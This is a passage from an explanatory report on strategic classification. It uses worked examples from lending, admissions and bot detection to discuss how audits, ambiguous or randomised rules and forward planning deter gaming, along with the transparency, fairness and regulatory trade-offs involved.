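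| Option | No audits | 5% detection | 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake assets | **0.2** | **0.3** | 1.0 |
| Raise income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** |

If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the applicant fakes their assets, and if it detects 40%, they earn the credential. The lender doesn't need to reach 40%, because detection rates of 20% for assets and 15% for income would make both fakes as expensive as the credential. Raising only the rate for assets wouldn't work, because the applicant would fake their income instead.

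Audits can ease the conflict between accuracy and resistance to gaming by letting the lender keep a predictive feature it would otherwise have to discard, but they also lead to false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that overall welfare is highest when audits are just frequent enough to deter gaming. They also find that a lender that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers few audits with severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent audits with lighter penalties. Both approaches can deter gaming equally well because only the product of the detection rate and the loss affects applicants' behavior. For example, a 2% chance of losing 20 deters as well as a 20% chance of losing 2.

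These are theoretical results, and they assume that applicants know the detection rates and that detection depends on which features someone fakes, not on how much they fake them. The applicant in the example also had an honest alternative within reach. An applicant without one will give up when audits make faking not worthwhile.

A platform would benefit less from auditing features. A bot that posts 5,000 tweets really has posted them, so checking the tweet count wouldn't expose it. The platform would have to check directly whether a human runs the account, for example by asking for identification, which would also inconvenience human users.

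### Deliberate ambiguity

An institution can also announce several possible rules and keep secret which one it will use. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, give the example of a firm whose coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Applicants who are good at both need no extra preparation. Those who are good at only one have to study the other to be sure of passing, and some will decide it isn't worth the effort.

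In the model, the real rule must be one of those announced, and the rest are decoys. People prepare for the worst case, so they change their features only if they have the means to satisfy every announced rule. The researchers train the real rule and the decoys together, so that the decoys discourage more unqualified people than qualified ones.

In a test on artificial data with two features, ordinary training, which ignored gaming, produced a classifier that was 62.9% accurate after gaming. Training that anticipated gaming but announced a single rule reached 88.4%. Announcing two possible rules raised accuracy to 94.5%, and announcing three raised it to 99.2%.

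The gain is so large because the researchers built the data so that no single straight line separates the two categories, but three lines together do. Each rule is one line, so people who try to satisfy all three sort themselves along a boundary that no single rule could produce. The experiment shows that ambiguity can improve accuracy, but real data may not have this structure.

Their other test used US survey data on employment in Alabama, with simulated responses. The institution announced a range for each weight instead of a list of rules. Accuracy rose as the researchers allowed wider ranges, then leveled off, and the trained classifier did not use the extra width. When the researchers trained a classifier for full transparency and added ambiguity afterwards, accuracy soon fell to 50%, no better than guessing on these balanced data. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that hiding only the cutoff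 can discourage gaming but cannot raise the best attainable accuracy above what the same kind of classifier could reach if nobody gamed.

The assumption that people prepare for the worst is plausible for a student with one chance at an exam, but much less so for someone who runs 300 bots. That operator can prepare 100 accounts for each of three possible rules, see which accounts survive, and copy them.

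### Randomised classifiers

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) proposes drawing a classifier at random for each prediction. Subjects know the possible classifiers and their probabilities, but not which one will classify them.

Suppose one detector relies on tweets and another on replies. Getting past either costs a bot's operator 1.2, and passing as human instead of being flagged is worth 2. If the platform always uses the same detector, the operator games it and gains 0.8. If the platform tosses a coin to choose the detector, gaming one still costs 1.2 but works only half the time, so it is worth 1 on average. Gaming both costs 2.4 and is worth 2. The operator therefore leaves the account alone. Randomizing prevents gaming here only because gaming is fairly expensive. If getting past each detector cost 0.8, the operator would game both and gain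 0.4.

The best random mixture can never be less accurate than the best fixed classifier, because the institution could give that classifier a probability of 100%. Geary and Gouk also claim to prove that a mixture is strictly better under two conditions. First, even the best fixed classifier must make some mistakes after gaming. Second, at least two classifiers must tie for best, and no single response by the subjects can be best against both. They suggest this can happen when features overlap, so that different classifiers can rely on different features.

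However, their proof assumes that the subjects' best response to a classifier is also the response that causes the most errors. This is true if only bots respond, but it can be false when qualified people also have to change their features, like the families who bought books to reach a threshold of 300. If a school tosses a coin between a rule about books and an equally accurate rule about music lessons, qualified families may find it too expensive to satisfy both and give up. The mixture would then be less accurate than either rule alone, even though both conditions hold. The paper contains no experiments, so how often randomisation helps in practice is unknown.

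### Planning for costs that shift

If this year's rule affects how much gaming will cost next year, an institution can take that into account. Alhanouti and colleagues model a university that chooses an admissions rule in each of two years. The first rule determines a range of possible gaming costs for the second year, and the university prepares for the worst in that range.

The simulation used published statistics to model applicants with two features, SAT scores and the number of extracurricular activities. It compared a university that plans ahead with one that ignores how its rule affects later costs. The table gives averages per 100 applicants, and the totals cover both years.

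| | Planning ahead | Ignoring the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, first year | 26.80 | 25.92 |
| Errors, second year | 7.43 | 23.74 |
| Errors, total | 34.23 | 49.66 |
| Unqualified applicants who gamed, total | 15.74 | 41.10 |
| Qualified applicants who gamed, total | 23.70 | 10.96 |

Planning ahead led to slightly more errors in the first year but far fewer in the second, so the two-year total was almost a third lower. But more than twice as many qualified applicants changed their features. Almost all of them did so in the first year, so they bore the burden of the change but applied too early to benefit from the drop in errors.

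The researchers chose the numbers that link the first rule to later costs, and the university that planned ahead knew that link. A real university would have to estimate the link, and the benefit of planning ahead could be much smaller if the estimate were wrong. The test preparation example supports the general idea that rules affect costs, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

### Transparency and equal treatment

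Ambiguity and randomisation make decisions harder to understand and challenge. A rejected applicant who knows only a range of possible rules can't check whether the lender followed the real one. An independent auditor could hold a sealed copy of the rule, but the applicant would have to trust the auditor.

Keeping people uninformed can also make the classifier less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) defines the price of opacity as the extra prediction error that results from hiding a classifier designed to withstand gaming. It gives a condition under which this price is positive and recommends transparency when that condition holds. For example, the school's 300-book requirement works because a deserving family with 101 books knows how many to buy. If the family has to guess and stops at 250, the school rejects a child it wanted to admit.

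Randomisation also raises a problem of equal treatment, because two identical applicants can get different answers by chance. Applicants who can reapply get another draw, which weakens the deterrent to gaming. Geary and Gouk acknowledge that existing regulations may limit the use of randomised classifiers, but suggest that these regulations may need rethinking.

Reducing unequal burdens can conflict with equal treatment. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) reports that on FICO credit data, separate thresholds for each group can produce a smaller gap in burden than a single threshold. But a lender using them would treat two people with the same score differently because of their race, and US law prohibits racial discrimination in lending. Lowering the single threshold would also narrow the gap, but it would allow more gaming.

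These objections are weaker in bot detection, where a platform doesn't owe bot operators an explanation. But it does owe one to humans it flags by mistake, and it can't give explanations only to them without knowing who they are.

### What official guidance says

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which is voluntary guidance, warns that systems optimized only for accuracy tend to be less robust to attack, and that systems optimized for robustness may be less accurate. It leaves organizations to decide which property to prioritize in each use and gives no formula for the decision.

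Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against inputs designed to make the model err. High-risk systems include those used for credit scoring, school admissions and hiring, but a social network's bot detector probably isn't high-risk.

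The article doesn't specify how to weigh accuracy against robustness when a provider can't increase both, or whether the stated accuracy should be accuracy before or after gaming. If A and B were credit models, a provider could report 80% for A and 75% for B, and a lender comparing the two would have no reason to choose B. If the provider also stated each model's gameable share and the interaction model behind it, the lender could calculate the break-even point.
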